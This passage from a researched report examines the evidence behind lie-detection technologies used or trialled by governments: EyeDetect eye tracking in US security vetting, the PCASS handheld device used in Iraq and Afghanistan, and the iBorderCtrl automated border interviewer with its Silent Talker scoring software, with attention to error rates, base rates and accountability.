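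The JASON review is 18 years old, and parts of it may be out of date. It examined lasers, radar and thermal cameras, not the ordinary cameras that Presage uses, and a modern camera may well measure a seated person's pulse accurately. The panel did not want the research to stop. It thought a heart rate rounded to the nearest ten beats might still be useful, and it recommended drawing on medical sensor research, setting clear measures of performance and having unbiased reviewers examine the plans. But a racing heart is as ambiguous when a better camera detects it as when a cuff does. The panel accepted that polygraph tests about specific incidents work well above chance, but found them "not useful for screening", which is the main purpose of Polygraph Next.

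The department refused to release the unclassified review in 2010 and released it only in February 2021, after a decade-long appeal (Aftergood, 2021, *Quest for Truth*). By then Credibility Assessment Modernization had been under way for about two years. Evidence on the new prototypes is no easier to get. In July 2024 the journalist Todd Feathers requested any accuracy results for the Presage and Altec systems, and the Pentagon's records office later sent him a final response (Feathers, 2024, *DIU credibility assessment open solicitation submissions*). DCSA has published no evidence that machine learning can overcome the polygraph's underlying limits, according to Digital Trends.

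## EyeDetect: an eye-tracking score tried in defence vetting

Before asking Congress to fund Polygraph Next, DCSA spent several years testing EyeDetect, a commercial lie detector that needs no examiner. The Utah company Converus introduced it in 2014. A camera records a person's eyes while they read statements on a screen, and a program turns the recording into a credibility score. DCSA had a national laboratory check the company's claims, which seldom happens in this field, and the results were poor.

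### Reading, pupils and mental effort

The person sits at a computer and answers "true" or "false" to a series of short statements. A clearance test might include "I have never given classified information to a foreign government." A high-speed infrared camera follows the eyes, according to Biometric Update. The software measures pupil size, the time spent on each statement and eye movements, such as a return to an earlier word. As in a polygraph test, reactions to one topic are meaningful only when compared with the same person's reactions to another.

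The patent application *Deception Detection Using Oculomotor Movements* describes combining the measurements in a discriminant function. This is a weighted sum, like PolyScore's. In simplified form:

score = w₁ × pupil change + w₂ × reading time + w₃ × rereading + …

The developers choose the weights that separate the average scores of known liars and known truth-tellers as much as possible, relative to the spread within each group. A cutoff between the two averages then determines the verdict. The patent applicants claim versions with sensitivity and specificity of at least 80%, but a patent claim defines the legal protection an inventor seeks and is not a test result.

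The test is based on the theory that lying takes more mental effort, or cognitive load, than telling the truth. In Utah Business' *Move over, polygraph*, Converus's chief executive, Todd Mickelsen, says this effort widens the pupils by up to a tenth of a millimetre, which is too little for an observer to see. Dimming the lights widens them far more, so the test depends on steady conditions.

Honest answers can take mental effort too. Ewout Meijer, a psychologist at Maastricht University, told The Intercept that a person asked what he did exactly a year ago may find it easier to invent a story than to remember. Many security questions are similarly hard to answer from memory. An honest applicant who has lived in five countries may have to think hard about whether she has "ever" failed to report a foreign contact, while a spy who settled on his answer years ago does not. Meijer still considers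 measuring cognitive load a possible alternative to the polygraph, which relies on emotional arousal. But fear also takes up attention, and Leonard Saxe, a psychologist at Brandeis University, said almost anyone would find such a test stressful.

Russ Warner, of Converus's management, replied that no test could separate liars from truthful people unless bodily changes correlated with deception. He is right, and an imperfect correlation can still be useful. But a correlation across a group of volunteers leaves much doubt about any one applicant, and it may weaken when the questions are vaguer than "Did you take the money?"

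### The developers' studies

The test grew out of work at the University of Utah. In *Lyin' Eyes*, Cook, Hacker and colleagues measured pupil responses and reading behaviour to look for an alternative to existing methods of security screening. John Kircher, a co-author, is now Converus's chief scientist. In *Laboratory and Field Research on the Ocular-motor Deception Test* (2016), Kircher and Raskin disclosed financial interests in the company and said the university had approved a plan to manage the conflict.

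The Utah researchers mostly used mock thefts, so they knew who was lying. Patnaik (2013), in *Ocular-motor methods for detecting deception*, compared direct statements about the crime with indirect statements about whether the person had lied on an earlier questionnaire about it. The indirect version is closer to security vetting, where applicants first fill in a long form.

In a dissertation with the same main title, Patnaik (2015) again had half the participants steal something, and tested the effects of practice with and without feedback, since a spy could rehearse. The experiment also varied the pause between statements, because the pupil's reaction to one statement may overlap with its reaction to the next. Kircher chaired the committee that approved the dissertation, and three of his co-authors on *Lyin' Eyes* sat on it. This is normal for a university department, but it means the study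 is not independent confirmation.

In the team's laboratory studies, the test correctly identified an average of 82.9% of guilty participants, so it missed about one in six. Converus usually claims an accuracy of 86% to 88%, depending on the type of test, as in its press release on Police1, *Advanced lie detection technologies help restore trust in law enforcement*. Very different error rates can produce the same overall accuracy. In a study with equal numbers of liars and truthful people, a test would be 87% accurate if it correctly classified 87% of each group, or if it correctly classified 78% of the liars and 96% of the truthful people.

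The National Research Council gives the example of 10,000 employees, 10 of whom are spies. If EyeDetect were 87% accurate for both spies and loyal employees, it would flag 8.7 spies on average and about 1,300 loyal employees. Fewer than 1% of those flagged would be spies.

According to Security Today's *Seeing Through the Lies* (2010), the researchers originally recommended a more modest use, giving the eye test first and a polygraph only to people who failed it. If the polygraph then did as well as in the simulated bomb study, and the two tests made independent errors, about 104 loyal employees would fail both, compared with about 800 who would fail the polygraph alone. But the combination would catch only 6.6 of the 10 spies, compared with 7.6 for the polygraph alone, because some spies would pass the eye test and never take the polygraph. In practice, more loyal employees would fail both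 tests, because the tests' errors would not be fully independent.

Warner says the company has shown that the test works across ages, languages and cultures. He also cites a study of more than 300 laboratory and field subjects that found no significant difference in eye responses between the two settings. This is relevant evidence, but it does not show that the verdicts in the field were correct. In 2020 a member of Converus's advisory board told MIT Technology Review that the database was still fairly small and came mostly from one laboratory. He said he would be reluctant to use the test in the field until others had replicated the results.

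### What happened when the government tested it

The Energy Department's Oak Ridge National Laboratory tested EyeDetect twice for NCCA. The second study, in fiscal 2022, focused on the Relevant Comparison Test format. Its results matched the previous year's and indicated "sub-par performance", according to the Department of Defense's *Fiscal Year (FY) 2024 Budget Estimates* (2023).

NCCA also tried EyeDetect at the Defense Intelligence Agency in fiscal 2022, on "personnel undergoing specialized training". Biometric Update describes the results as mixed. In the 2023 budget document, the department gave no result for this trial and wrote only that a second one would correct "issues" that had emerged. Those issues could concern the test's accuracy or the way the trial was run.

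| Fiscal year | Money for eye tracking | Work done or planned |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $3 million, added by Congress | First Oak Ridge study; plans for one or two field trials |
| 2022 | $3 million, added by Congress | Second Oak Ridge study; trial at the Defense Intelligence Agency |
| 2023 | $3 million, added by Congress | Plans for a third Oak Ridge study, a second Defense Intelligence Agency trial, research on border issues and a government algorithm |
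| 2024 | Another addition by Congress | University research and work on the algorithm |
| 2025 | None | No plans |

The Oak Ridge studies are the best independent evidence on EyeDetect, and they count against it. But the department's budget documents give no sample sizes or error rates and do not define "sub-par", which could describe a test that is right 80% of the time or one that is barely better than chance. NCCA had asked for scenarios relevant to the federal government. These may be harder than the thefts in Utah, so both sets of results could be accurate.

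Congress provided the $9 million for the first three years without a request from the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA). DCSA (2021) described the first $3 million as a one-time addition, but Congress repeated it. The agency told Biometric Update that it was evaluating commercial systems "in response to a congressional requirement". The Intercept reported that Converus had spent hundreds of thousands of dollars lobbying intelligence and defence agencies, but this does not establish that the lobbying led to the funding.

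After the poor results, NCCA widened the research. It planned for Oak Ridge to test another format, the Multi-issue Comparison Test, and for the University of Maryland's Applied Research Laboratory for Intelligence and Security to study that format with questions relevant to the Texas–Mexico border. The Maryland laboratory would also evaluate VeriFeye, an early smartphone version. Biometric Update reports that Texas A&M University's Bush School carried out field trials. Unnamed insiders told the publication that the border questions were a way to test a different population under different stresses. HigherGov's *Insider Threat*, a summary of the budget line, also lists the University of South Carolina as a partner.

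Asking whether a different format works better is reasonable, but if an agency tries enough formats, groups of people and scoring methods, one will probably look good by chance. NCCA could guard against this by setting the required error rates in advance and testing the best-performing version on new people.

### The Oak Ridge algorithm

NCCA also wanted Oak Ridge to use machine learning to build a scoring algorithm that the government would control. The laboratory would use the same eye measurements but replace Converus's rule for turning them into a verdict. A new rule could help if Converus had chosen poor weights, but not much if honest and dishonest people's eyes behave too similarly when the questions are about espionage.

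With government ownership, an outside reviewer could examine the features, weights and cutoff without asking a company to reveal trade secrets, provided the government doesn't keep the algorithm secret. NCCA would also have a stake in the product it is supposed to judge, having paid for it after finding the commercial version inadequate.

The algorithm also needs examples from people known to have lied or told the truth. The Department of Defense's *Fiscal Year (FY) 2023 Budget Estimates* (2022) describes a plan to collect field data and compare them with "pristine clinical data". Field data would show how well the equipment works with real staff in imperfect rooms, but not which staff had lied.

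### Did the eye test move into continuous vetting?

DCSA has replaced reinvestigations every five or ten years with continuous vetting, which uses automated checks of criminal and other records to watch clearance holders. Biometric Update infers that EyeDetect and similar tools will supply data to this system, but budget records only weakly support this.

The argument relies partly on a transfer of nearly $8 million from the Insider Threat budget line to a new account for the Pentagon's insider threat centre, which collects reports about trusted staff. But the old line paid for the centre's system as well as eye research. The system accounted for $9.4 million of the line's $12.4 million in fiscal 2023, and for 2024 the agency requested money for that system alone. The transfer may therefore only have moved the centre's existing funding to a separate account. HigherGov's *Countering Threats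 Automated Platform* lists a request of $6.1 million for the new account in 2025. HigherGov attributes the lack of plans for eye research that year to a realignment of funds.

Biometric Update also notes that the 2026 budget papers still mention collecting EyeDetect data from "one or more field locations", although they list no new money for it. The May 2021 budget paper contains the same phrase, so officials may have copied it from year to year. The article's other evidence is a remark by Heather Green, then a senior DCSA official, that continuous vetting would one day use a biometric data source. She was discussing criminal records and may have meant only fingerprint matching.

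The agency has considered uses outside the laboratory. In 2021 it planned to buy systems, licences and training for "forward deployed and more austere conditions". It also considered adding the eye test to a computer-generated interviewer, an idea similar to the avatar in its slide of May 2025. More recently, a spokesperson told Biometric Update that DCSA expected to give the research results to decision makers to inform "future potential use". That could include vetting, but it is not evidence that an eye score has affected anyone's clearance.

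### A rule that names the polygraph

In 2023 Warner told The Intercept that two directives "currently prohibit the use of any credibility assessment solution other than polygraph". They were the Defense Department's instruction on polygraph procedures, number 5210.91, and Security Executive Agent Directive 2, from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which covers polygraph tests for clearances across the government. Converus was lobbying to change these rules, so Warner was not a neutral interpreter, but he had little reason to invent a ban on his own product.

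His account is probably too broad as a description of everything the Defense Department does. The department's 2007 directive covered potential new techniques as well as existing ones, and American forces in war zones used a handheld device that was not a full polygraph. The department can therefore authorise other tests for some purposes, even if it has not done so for clearances.

Biometric Update describes a different obstacle. Directives 3 and 4 in the same intelligence series govern what clearance holders must report and how adjudicators decide, and neither authorises eye measurements or algorithmic credibility scores as evidence. The intelligence director's office issued a separate directive when it wanted to allow social media checks. The lack of authorisation protects an applicant less than a ban would, because an agency can argue that it has discretion to use a test the rules don't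 mention. When asked about possible changes, DCSA referred the question to the intelligence director's office.

The restriction has probably done some good. Converus says more than 50 American law enforcement agencies use EyeDetect to screen job candidates and conduct investigations. Captain Matthew Sly of the Idaho State Police praised it for taking just under an hour, compared with three hours for a polygraph. Without the need for approval, federal clearance offices could have bought it for its speed too. The requirement gave NCCA time to discover that the test did not perform well enough.

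But a rule that names one instrument does not set a standard of accuracy, so the polygraph satisfies it despite the National Research Council's findings. The rule also encourages vendors to relabel other products as polygraphs. Converus sells EyeDetect+, which adds polygraph-style sensors to the eye camera, as "the first automated polygraph", and recommends it in a press release to police agencies that require a polygraph. The company claims it is 89% to 91% accurate. A rule that required independently measured error rates would apply equally to EyeDetect, EyeDetect+ and the ordinary polygraph.

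The other gap is research, because an agency can test staff with an unapproved tool as long as it calls the exercise an evaluation. The people tested at the Defense Intelligence Agency were real personnel, and the department's budget documents contain nothing about whether they could refuse, who saw their scores or what would happen if one of them failed. Even if no score entered a personnel file, a supervisor who learned of a bad result might view that person differently. The department could reduce this risk by keeping individual scores from supervisors and adjudicators until it approves the technique. Admissions are harder to deal with, since a security agency is unlikely to ignore a confession of espionage made during an experiment. Participants would at least need to know this before the test began.

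## The handheld lie detector used in Iraq and Afghanistan

Besides the polygraph, the Defense Department has approved only one lie detector for operational use, a handheld device called the Preliminary Credibility Assessment Screening System (PCASS). American forces began taking it to war zones in 2008. The Pentagon wanted to use it to screen local police officers and interpreters before they entered US bases, and to shorten lists of suspects after roadside bombings, according to IRE's *Accuracy questioned in military's hand-held lie detectors*. The screen turns green for truthful, red for deceptive or yellow for no decision, so the operator doesn't interpret any charts. By 2008 the project had cost $2.5 million, according to Lowering the Bar's *Hand-Held Lie Detector Deployed*.

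### Two sensors and a colour

Lafayette Instrument built the device, called PCASS, around a rugged commercial pocket computer. *Efficacy of Prototype Credibility Assessment Technologies* (2007), a test report by the research contractor Battelle, describes its sensors. Electrodes on two fingertips measure skin conductance, and a clip on the finger between them shines light into the skin to measure changes in blood volume. PCASS has no breathing tubes or blood pressure cuff, so it records fewer signals than a polygraph.

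The operator first interviews the person for about half an hour and goes over the questions. Battelle's operators used eight questions: two relevant, three comparison, two irrelevant and one "sacrifice relevant" question, which introduces the subject and absorbs the first nervous reaction. In Afghanistan, the questions might range from whether the lights are on to whether the person belongs to the Taliban. The operator then asks a question every 25 seconds and goes through the list three times, which takes 10 to 15 minutes.

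The operator taps the screen when each question begins, according to an entry on a British polygraph website, *Preliminary Credibility Assessment Screening System (PCASS)*. An algorithm from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory then weighs the reactions that follow each tap and selects the colour. In the field an interpreter usually asks the questions, so a soldier may have to mark the start of a sentence in a language he doesn't understand. If he taps late, the algorithm could link a reaction to the wrong moment. Battelle couldn't measure this problem because all its participants were native English speakers.

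The laboratory was eventually more open about PCASS than it had been about PolyScore. John Harris and Allan McQuarrie described the PCASS algorithm in a report for the Pentagon's Counterintelligence Field Activity. The NBC News website, msnbc.com, obtained the report under the Freedom of Information Act, and AntiPolygraph.org lists it in its *Polygraph Document Vault*.

### The memorandum of October 2007

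James Clapper, then the under secretary of defense for intelligence, approved PCASS for operations in a memorandum of 29 October 2007. The Department of Defense cancelled the memorandum in 2010 and absorbed it into its general instruction on polygraph procedures. The main limit is that nobody may use the device on "U.S. persons", except in training. Operators may use it only in the field, to screen "persons of interest" who voluntarily consent. The result may not be the sole means of validating information of intelligence value.

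There is a reasonable case for treating foreigners differently, because an American applicant can take a full polygraph and has records that investigators can check, while an Afghan recruit may have almost no records. But the instruction also protects the two groups differently, since its appeal procedure covers only polygraph tests. The rule against relying on the result alone concerns intelligence information, and doesn't clearly prevent a commander from dismissing a cleaner over a red screen. Consent also means less when people may lose their job for refusing.

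The people who tested the device had close ties to those who wanted it. The Counterintelligence Field Activity paid for its development, and in January 2007 the Pentagon put the same agency in charge of the whole polygraph programme, as FAS reported. *Validation Studies for the Preliminary Credibility Assessment Screening System (PCASS)* (Senter, Waller and Krapohl, 2006) describes the early tests, which the department's polygraph institute ran. Battelle, an outside contractor, also studied the device, but the institute, by then renamed the Defense Academy for Credibility Assessment, commissioned that study and trained the operators for it.

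### Accuracy with and without the yellow results

Battelle recruited 71 adults around Columbus, Ohio. It sent 36 of them to steal a ring from a receptionist's drawer and told the other 35 only that someone had stolen one. It paid everyone $15 an hour and promised another $50 to anyone the device classified as truthful. Of the thieves, 33 got red, one got green and two got yellow. Of the truthful people, 23 got green, four got red and eight got yellow. Anyone who got yellow, which meant no verdict, took the test again, and these ten people got yellow both times.

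Battelle calculated an overall accuracy of 91.8% without the yellow results and 78.9% with them counted as errors. The two figures are related as follows:

accuracy among everyone = accuracy among those with a verdict × share who got a verdict

Here that is 91.8% × 61/71 = 78.9%. The choice matters most for truthful people, who got most of the yellow results.

| Treatment of yellow | Thieves classified correctly | Truthful people classified correctly | Overall |
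|---|---|---|---|
| Left out | 33 of 34 (97.1%) | 23 of 27 (85.2%) | 91.8% |
| Counted as an error | 33 of 36 (91.7%) | 23 of 35 (65.7%) | 78.9% |
| Treated as red | 35 of 36 (97.2%) | 23 of 35 (65.7%) | 81.7% |
| Treated as green | 33 of 36 (91.7%) | 31 of 35 (88.6%) | 90.1% |

If yellow results are left out, the accuracy figure covers only the people who got a verdict, and developers can raise it by moving the cutoffs for red and green further apart. A device that gave a verdict on only the ten easiest cases in a hundred could be right about all ten and be advertised as 100% accurate. Counting yellow results as errors is harsh, though, because they aren't false accusations. The last two rows matter more to a worker at a gate, because they depend on what the soldiers do with a yellow screen. If they turn the person away, a third of honest workers lose out.

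Battelle also left out four tests that ended with a white screen and the message "Not Enough Data". Counting them too lowers the accuracy to 75%. One of the four people later admitted researching and using countermeasures, and a security test should not drop such people from its results.

The sample was also small. Battelle reported a 95% confidence interval of 52.5% to 78.9% for truthful people, but those figures match a 90% interval. The usual 95% interval would be about 50% to 81%.

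The Defense Academy for Credibility Assessment's slide presentation *Preliminary Credibility Assessment Screening System (PCASS)* (2008) gives an accuracy of 80% to 92% in laboratory studies, "excluding inconclusives". Bill Dedman of msnbc.com reported a range of 82% to 90%. In his article, quoted in Schneier on Security's *Pentagon May Issue Pocket Lie Detectors to Afghan Soldiers*, he wrote that these were the only accuracy figures sent up the chain of command before the device was approved. The two ranges may come from different presentations, since the released file contains two. Both leave out inconclusive (yellow) results, a practice the National Research Council had criticised in 2003.

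The 92% at the top of the academy's range matches Battelle's result, which seems to have been one of the better ones. The polygraph website's entry combines five laboratory studies and gives an accuracy of 80% after excluding inconclusive results, which were about 23% of the total. When those are included, PCASS gave the right result for only about 62% of the people tested.

Even these results come from easy conditions. Half of Battelle's participants were guilty, a far higher share than a commander would expect among the cooks and interpreters on a base. All had some education beyond high school, and a guilty participant who failed expected to lose only the $50 bonus, which Battelle eventually paid to everyone who completed the test. Stephen Fienberg, the statistician who headed the National Research Council's study, called sending the device to war zones without serious scientific assessment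 "a mockery of what we advocated" (quoted in Dedman's article, as reposted on the blog Feral Jundi).

### Red screens at Camp Cropper and in Kabul

The army was trying PCASS on Iraqis six months before Clapper approved it. The U.S. Army's *Evaluation of the Preliminary Credibility Assessment Screening System (PCASS)* (2007) is a two-page memo by David Thompson, who led a team of intelligence interviewers at Camp Cropper, an American detention camp in Baghdad. His team tested 46 Iraqi correction officers, some of them new recruits, and 26 interpreters. It had already screened and cleared all 72. Twenty of the officers and seven of the interpreters got a red result.

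If Battelle's error rates had held in Baghdad, about 23 of the 72 people would have had to be lying to produce that many red results. This is possible, since Thompson wrote that people with militia ties had passed earlier screening and were working in the programme. Frightened Iraqis may instead have set off far more false alarms than volunteers in Ohio. The team had no ground truth to decide between these explanations. One of its main concerns was whether officers would be willing to carry information from prisoners to people outside, and no record could establish what they intended to do.

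Thompson planned to re-question everyone who had a red result and to report how often the device had been right. That report would be the most useful document in the case, but it isn't among those msnbc.com obtained.

PCASS later had a much larger role in Afghanistan, where Afghan soldiers and police officers were killing the foreign troops who worked beside them. *Counterintelligence in Afghanistan* (Reis, 2020) cites a count by Walters and Traugutt of more than 30,000 examinations by Afghan intelligence units between December 2012 and June 2016. The units removed more than 400 Afghans from positions close to coalition forces. Reis credits the device with deterring attackers and identifying threats, but relies on observation and conversations with advisers and Afghan officers. He gives no comparison with units that didn't use it. Foreign troops were also leaving during those years, which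 would have reduced the attacks anyway.

The advisers Reis met thought the volume of examinations was too high for good quality, and the Afghan units struggled to keep operators, who worked long hours.

It is unclear when use of PCASS ended. Reis found the programme still running in Kabul between July 2017 and February 2018, and American teams trained Afghan instructors in 2018. The Defense Department still listed PCASS as an approved tool in March 2020. The Afghan programme is very unlikely to have survived the fall of the government in August 2021, but use may have continued elsewhere.

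### Who could explain a red screen

A reviewer can ask a polygraph examiner why a reaction scored −2 rather than −1, but nobody at Camp Cropper could have explained why the device showed a red screen. Reis considers it an advantage that the device takes the examiner out of the decision, and this does remove one source of inconsistency. But it also divided the examiner's responsibility among people who each knew only part of what had happened.

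The designers at Johns Hopkins knew the algorithm best, since they chose its features and weights and could have explained how a given set of reactions produced a red result. But they never met the person being tested or heard how the interpreter phrased the question. To find out whether their program misjudged Afghans, they would have needed field results from people known to have lied or told the truth. The department tells units to supply data for research and to write a comprehensive report on all their examinations when a deployment ends. These reports can include the number of red results, but they can rarely show which were wrong. The laboratory also could not have corrected an error alone, because the director of the Defense Intelligence Agency has to approve changes to the software.

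According to the polygraph website's entry, the designers built the algorithm to minimise false negatives. That choice is easy to defend in a war, because one infiltrator can kill several soldiers. But it also affects how many honest people come under suspicion, and an official should have to justify it. It isn't clear who made the choice. The Counterintelligence Field Activity commissioned the algorithm, the laboratory wrote it and Clapper approved the finished device. If Dedman was right about the figures that went up the chain of command, nobody had told Clapper how many truthful people failed to get a green result. Only his superiors, Congress or the department's inspector general could have made him reconsider.

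The operator could see whether the person was ill, terrified or confused by the translation, and he controlled the wording of the questions and the placement of the sensors, but he could not change the score. Battelle's two operators had backgrounds in security and law enforcement, but their PCASS training was a one-week course with 11 practice tests each. The 2010 rules added an internship of 25 supervised examinations, the same number required of a polygraph examiner. They also require a supervisor to review every result and allow him to order a new test. That supervisor may be another PCASS operator, who can spot a badly worded question but knows no more about the algorithm's weights than the operator he supervises.

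The commander decided how to act on the result. He knew how much harm an attack could do and how badly he needed interpreters, but the test gave him only a colour and a short report. He could ignore a red result, but he would have to explain himself if the man later planted a bomb. If he turned away an honest interpreter, he would probably never find out. He therefore had a reason to follow the device that was unrelated to its accuracy, in addition to any automation bias.

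When a red result was wrong, only the person tested knew for certain, and they had no formal way to challenge it. A Department of Defense directive requires safeguards for people's rights and privacy only where American law or the department's own rules demand them. The department could have partly addressed this problem by making one official responsible for the cutoffs and giving every commander the full table of errors, including yellow results.

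### Only sorting people for further questioning

Supporters of PCASS answered much of this by saying that the device never decided anything. The academy called the test "triage" in its slides. Thompson wrote that a red result would show interviewers where to concentrate, and he compared the device with the "fallible gut feeling" they had before. He added that the army had lowered its standards for new interviewers as demand grew. The academy promised only that PCASS, properly used, would improve on current practice.

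The device could save interviewers time by helping them decide whom to question first. If 20 of 1,000 local workers were infiltrators and Battelle's rates held, about 130 people would get a red result, 18 of them infiltrators. Interviewers who started with this group would find one infiltrator in every seven people, compared with one in fifty if they picked workers at random. The Afghan figures also give some support to this defence of the device. At Battelle's rate of false alarms, 30,000 examinations of honest people would produce about 3,400 red results, but the Afghan units removed only about 400 people. Either the device gave far fewer false alarms than in Ohio, or most people with a red result kept their posts after further checks.

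Sorting is harmless, though, only if the next step can clear an honest person. At Camp Cropper, the next step was another interview with the same team, which had already cleared these people and now knew they had failed. Thompson called what interviewers would do after a red result "exploitation". A militia member might confess under such questioning, but nothing an honest officer said could prove he had no ties. Afghan units had a better follow-up, a system called CELLEX that extracts contacts, messages and deleted data from phones. This data can contradict or confirm a red result, and it doesn't depend on how nervous the phone's owner is.

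A green result can also protect an infiltrator from suspicion, just as passing a polygraph can protect a spy. Battelle's device passed only one in 36 mock thieves, but they were amateurs who had received their instructions minutes earlier, whereas an insurgent group could prepare its recruits for weeks.

Battelle compared PCASS with chance, at 50%, and not with an experienced interviewer, so its test could not show whether PCASS improved on current practice, as the academy had promised. The army could have randomly assigned applicants to an interview alone or an interview with PCASS, then counted how many in each group later proved to be infiltrators and how many honest people each method turned away. Infiltrators are rare and some would never be discovered, so the trial would have needed thousands of people. The Afghan programme was testing about 700 a month.

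## Automated interviewers at borders: iBorderCtrl and AVATAR

A soldier with a PCASS device still had to ask the questions or have an interpreter ask them. Researchers working with border agencies have tried to automate the interview too, using an animated officer that questions travellers while software analyses their reactions. The best-documented attempt is iBorderCtrl (Intelligent Portable Control System), a European research project that received €4.5 million of public money. The EU's Research Executive Agency signed the grant agreement in April 2016 for a three-year period starting that September, according to the EU General Court's *Sentenza del Tribunale (Decima Sezione)* (2021).

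### An interview at home

The project aimed to speed up checks on people from outside the EU who cross its land borders. Travellers would first fill in forms online and upload documents such as a passport, a visa and proof of funds, according to SiliconANGLE's *EU will launch an AI lie detector at various borders* (2018). They would then sit in front of a webcam and answer questions from a computer-generated border guard. At the crossing itself, other tools would check their faces and documents, and a risk assessment tool would support the human guard's decision. Sánchez-Monedero and Dencik (2019), in *The politics of deceptive borders*, explain that a guard would question anyone whose answers the software had classified as probably deceptive. Human guards would make every final decision, according to Intelligent Automation Network's *Can You Trick an AI Lie Detector?*

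SecurityBrief UK's *EU to roll out digital lie detectors at border security checkpoints* (2018) reported that the consortium had chosen Hungary, Greece and Latvia for its trials, which would begin in the laboratory so that border guards could get used to the system. Some news reports treated the pilot as the start of real use, but the funding agency described it as a test of new technologies that would not produce a working system for real customers. This description later helped the agency in court.

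*Intelligent Deception Detection through Machine Based Interviewing* (O'Shea, Crockett and colleagues, 2018) describes an animated officer who wore a uniform to give him "an air of authority". In the final version, his attitude would change from question to question, depending on how deceptive the last answer had seemed. If the software misjudged a truthful traveller's first answer and the officer became sterner, the traveller might grow nervous and look more suspicious on the next question, so one error could lead to others. The study used a still picture with a synthetic voice, so it could not show whether this happens.

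### How Silent Talker scores a face

The software that scores the interview, Silent Talker, comes from Manchester Metropolitan University. Janet Rothwell, one of its developers, was a student in Leeds in 1980 when the serial killer the Yorkshire Ripper murdered a woman from the next dormitory. The police had interviewed and released him nine times. Rothwell wondered whether a computer could have flagged something odd in his behaviour, according to MIT Technology Review's *Lie detectors have always been suspect. AI has made the problem worse* (2020).

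Silent Talker uses a chain of small neural networks. The first ones find the head and each eye in every frame of the video. Others determine the state of each part, such as whether the left eye is closed or half closed. The program then summarises how these states change over one second (30 frames) as 38 numbers called channels, which cover the eyes, the face and the angle of the head, among other things. A final network turns the channels into a score from −1 (truthful) to +1 (deceptive).

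The score for a whole answer is the average over all its usable one-second slices:

D = (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ) / n

Here d₁ to dₙ are the scores of the individual slices. In the 2018 study, an average of +0.05 or more meant "deceptive", −0.05 or less meant "truthful", and anything in between meant "unknown". If three slices score +0.4, −0.5 and +0.4, the average is +0.1 and the program classifies the answer as deceptive, even though the slice with the strongest score indicated truthfulness. The researchers set the cutoffs by hand using data from the same experiment, which may have made the results look better than they would on new people.

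The developers accept that no single gesture gives a liar away. The program finds its own combinations of gestures, which they consider an advantage because it then doesn't depend on any psychologist's theory being right. But this also makes the verdict hard to explain. According to Patrick Breyer's *iBorderCtrl*, the developers say they do not know what the system treats as signs of deception, so they could not tell a traveller why she had failed.

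Sánchez-Monedero and Dencik also doubt that an ordinary webcam is fast enough to capture micro-expressions, the facial expressions that some psychologists link to hidden emotions. These last between 1/25 and 1/5 of a second, and researchers typically film them at 200 frames per second. At 30 frames per second, the shortest would fill about one frame. The objection is only partly fair, because O'Shea and colleagues say that Silent Talker measures "microgestures", such as an eyelid dropping halfway, rather than expressions of emotion. But the camera could also miss very quick eyelid movements.

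### Thirty-two people and a suitcase

O'Shea and colleagues tested the deception module on 32 volunteers, although the paper's abstract mentions only 30. Fifteen told the truth. They packed a suitcase with ordinary holiday items, used their own names and answered questions about a real friend or relative. The other 17 received a false name, a short life story and an invented relative. A research assistant then hid a forbidden item in a perfume box in each suitcase. The item was a test tube that supposedly contained an infectious disease, a bag of soap powder that stood for drugs, or a forbidden food or farm product such as seeds.

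All 32 participants answered the same 13 questions, including "What is in your case?" and "Where were you born?" The interviews produced 86,586 one-second slices of video, or about 200 per person for each question. Some answers, such as a first name, take only a few seconds, so the slices must have overlapped heavily. With so much overlap and so few participants, the number of slices is a poor measure of how much the program had to learn from.

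The researchers first trained the program on most of the slices and tested it on the rest. It classified about 97% of them correctly, but the training data included other slices from the same people, some of them probably almost identical. Sánchez-Monedero and Dencik say this method cannot be justified as a validation. The researchers then left out one truthful person and one liar, trained the program on the other 30 people, and tested it on the pair. They did this nine times with randomly chosen pairs. Average accuracy fell to 75.55% for truthful people and 73.66% for liars.

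| Test | Truthful person | Accuracy | Lying person | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Man | 100% | Man | 57% |
| 2 | Man | 50% | Woman | 36% |
| 3 | Man | 50% | Woman | 100% |
| 4 | Man | 90% | Woman | 100% |
| 5 | Man | 100% | Man | 10% |
| 6 | Man | 72% | Man | 100% |
| 7 | Man | 100% | Woman | 100% |
| 8 | Woman | 38% | Woman | 100% |
| 9 | Man | 80% | Man | 60% |

The accuracy percentages must refer to parts of each interview, since a single verdict on a person can only be right or wrong. They range from 10% to 100%, so the averages are very uncertain. A rough 95% confidence interval for the average accuracy on liars is 47% to 100%, which includes the 50% expected from guessing.

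The program may also have been biased against women. According to Sánchez-Monedero and Dencik, one of the 38 channels recorded the participant's gender. Seven of the ten women in the study were liars, compared with 10 of the 22 men, so the program could have learned to treat being a woman as a sign of deception. Consistent with this, average accuracy was 87% for lying women but 57% for lying men, and 80% for truthful men but 38% for the one truthful woman in the tests. The sample is far too small to prove a bias, but O'Shea and colleagues themselves warned that the imbalance in gender and ethnicity might have affected the results.

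The liars also had to recite a life story they had just learned, while the truthful people talked about their own lives. The program may therefore have detected the effort of remembering a script. As with EyeDetect, honest answers can take effort too. The researchers tried to make some of the lies more serious, for example by showing some volunteers a video about turning a disease into a weapon. But the volunteers had been told to lie, and they risked neither losing a visa nor being arrested.

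O'Shea and colleagues described their work as a first stage. They wanted to know whether a machine could detect deception in an automated interview better than chance, and said the program needed more training data from a wider range of people. A small study is a normal way to begin such research, but it was a weak basis for a trial at three countries' borders.

### A thousand travellers

Sánchez-Monedero and Dencik applied these error rates to a border where 5% of travellers lie. Of every 1,000 travellers, the software would flag 37 of the 50 liars and 232 of the 950 people telling the truth. Only about one in seven of those flagged would be lying. A quarter of all travellers would have to lie before a flagged traveller was as likely to be lying as telling the truth.

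Guards would then have to question 269 of the 1,000 people more closely, although the project was meant to make crossings faster. They might still save time if the other 731 could pass with fewer checks, but 13 of those people would be liars.

Border guards can check some answers immediately, which gives them an advantage over the agencies that vet clearance holders. If a traveller says there is nothing forbidden in her suitcase, a guard can open it. A false alarm about luggage may therefore cause an honest person only a few minutes' delay and some embarrassment. A guard can't check so directly whether a tourist plans to go home, so a bad score on that question is much harder to rebut.

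The same advantage would have made a proper field test possible. Guards could have searched a random sample of suitcases regardless of the score and counted how often the software was right about their contents. The project apparently collected much less data. According to Breyer, the EU's home affairs commissioner admitted in reply to his parliamentary questions that the project had not evaluated the error rate, whether it was higher for some groups, or even what share of people the software had classified as possible liars. The project could have calculated that share without knowing who had lied.

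### Breyer v Research Executive Agency

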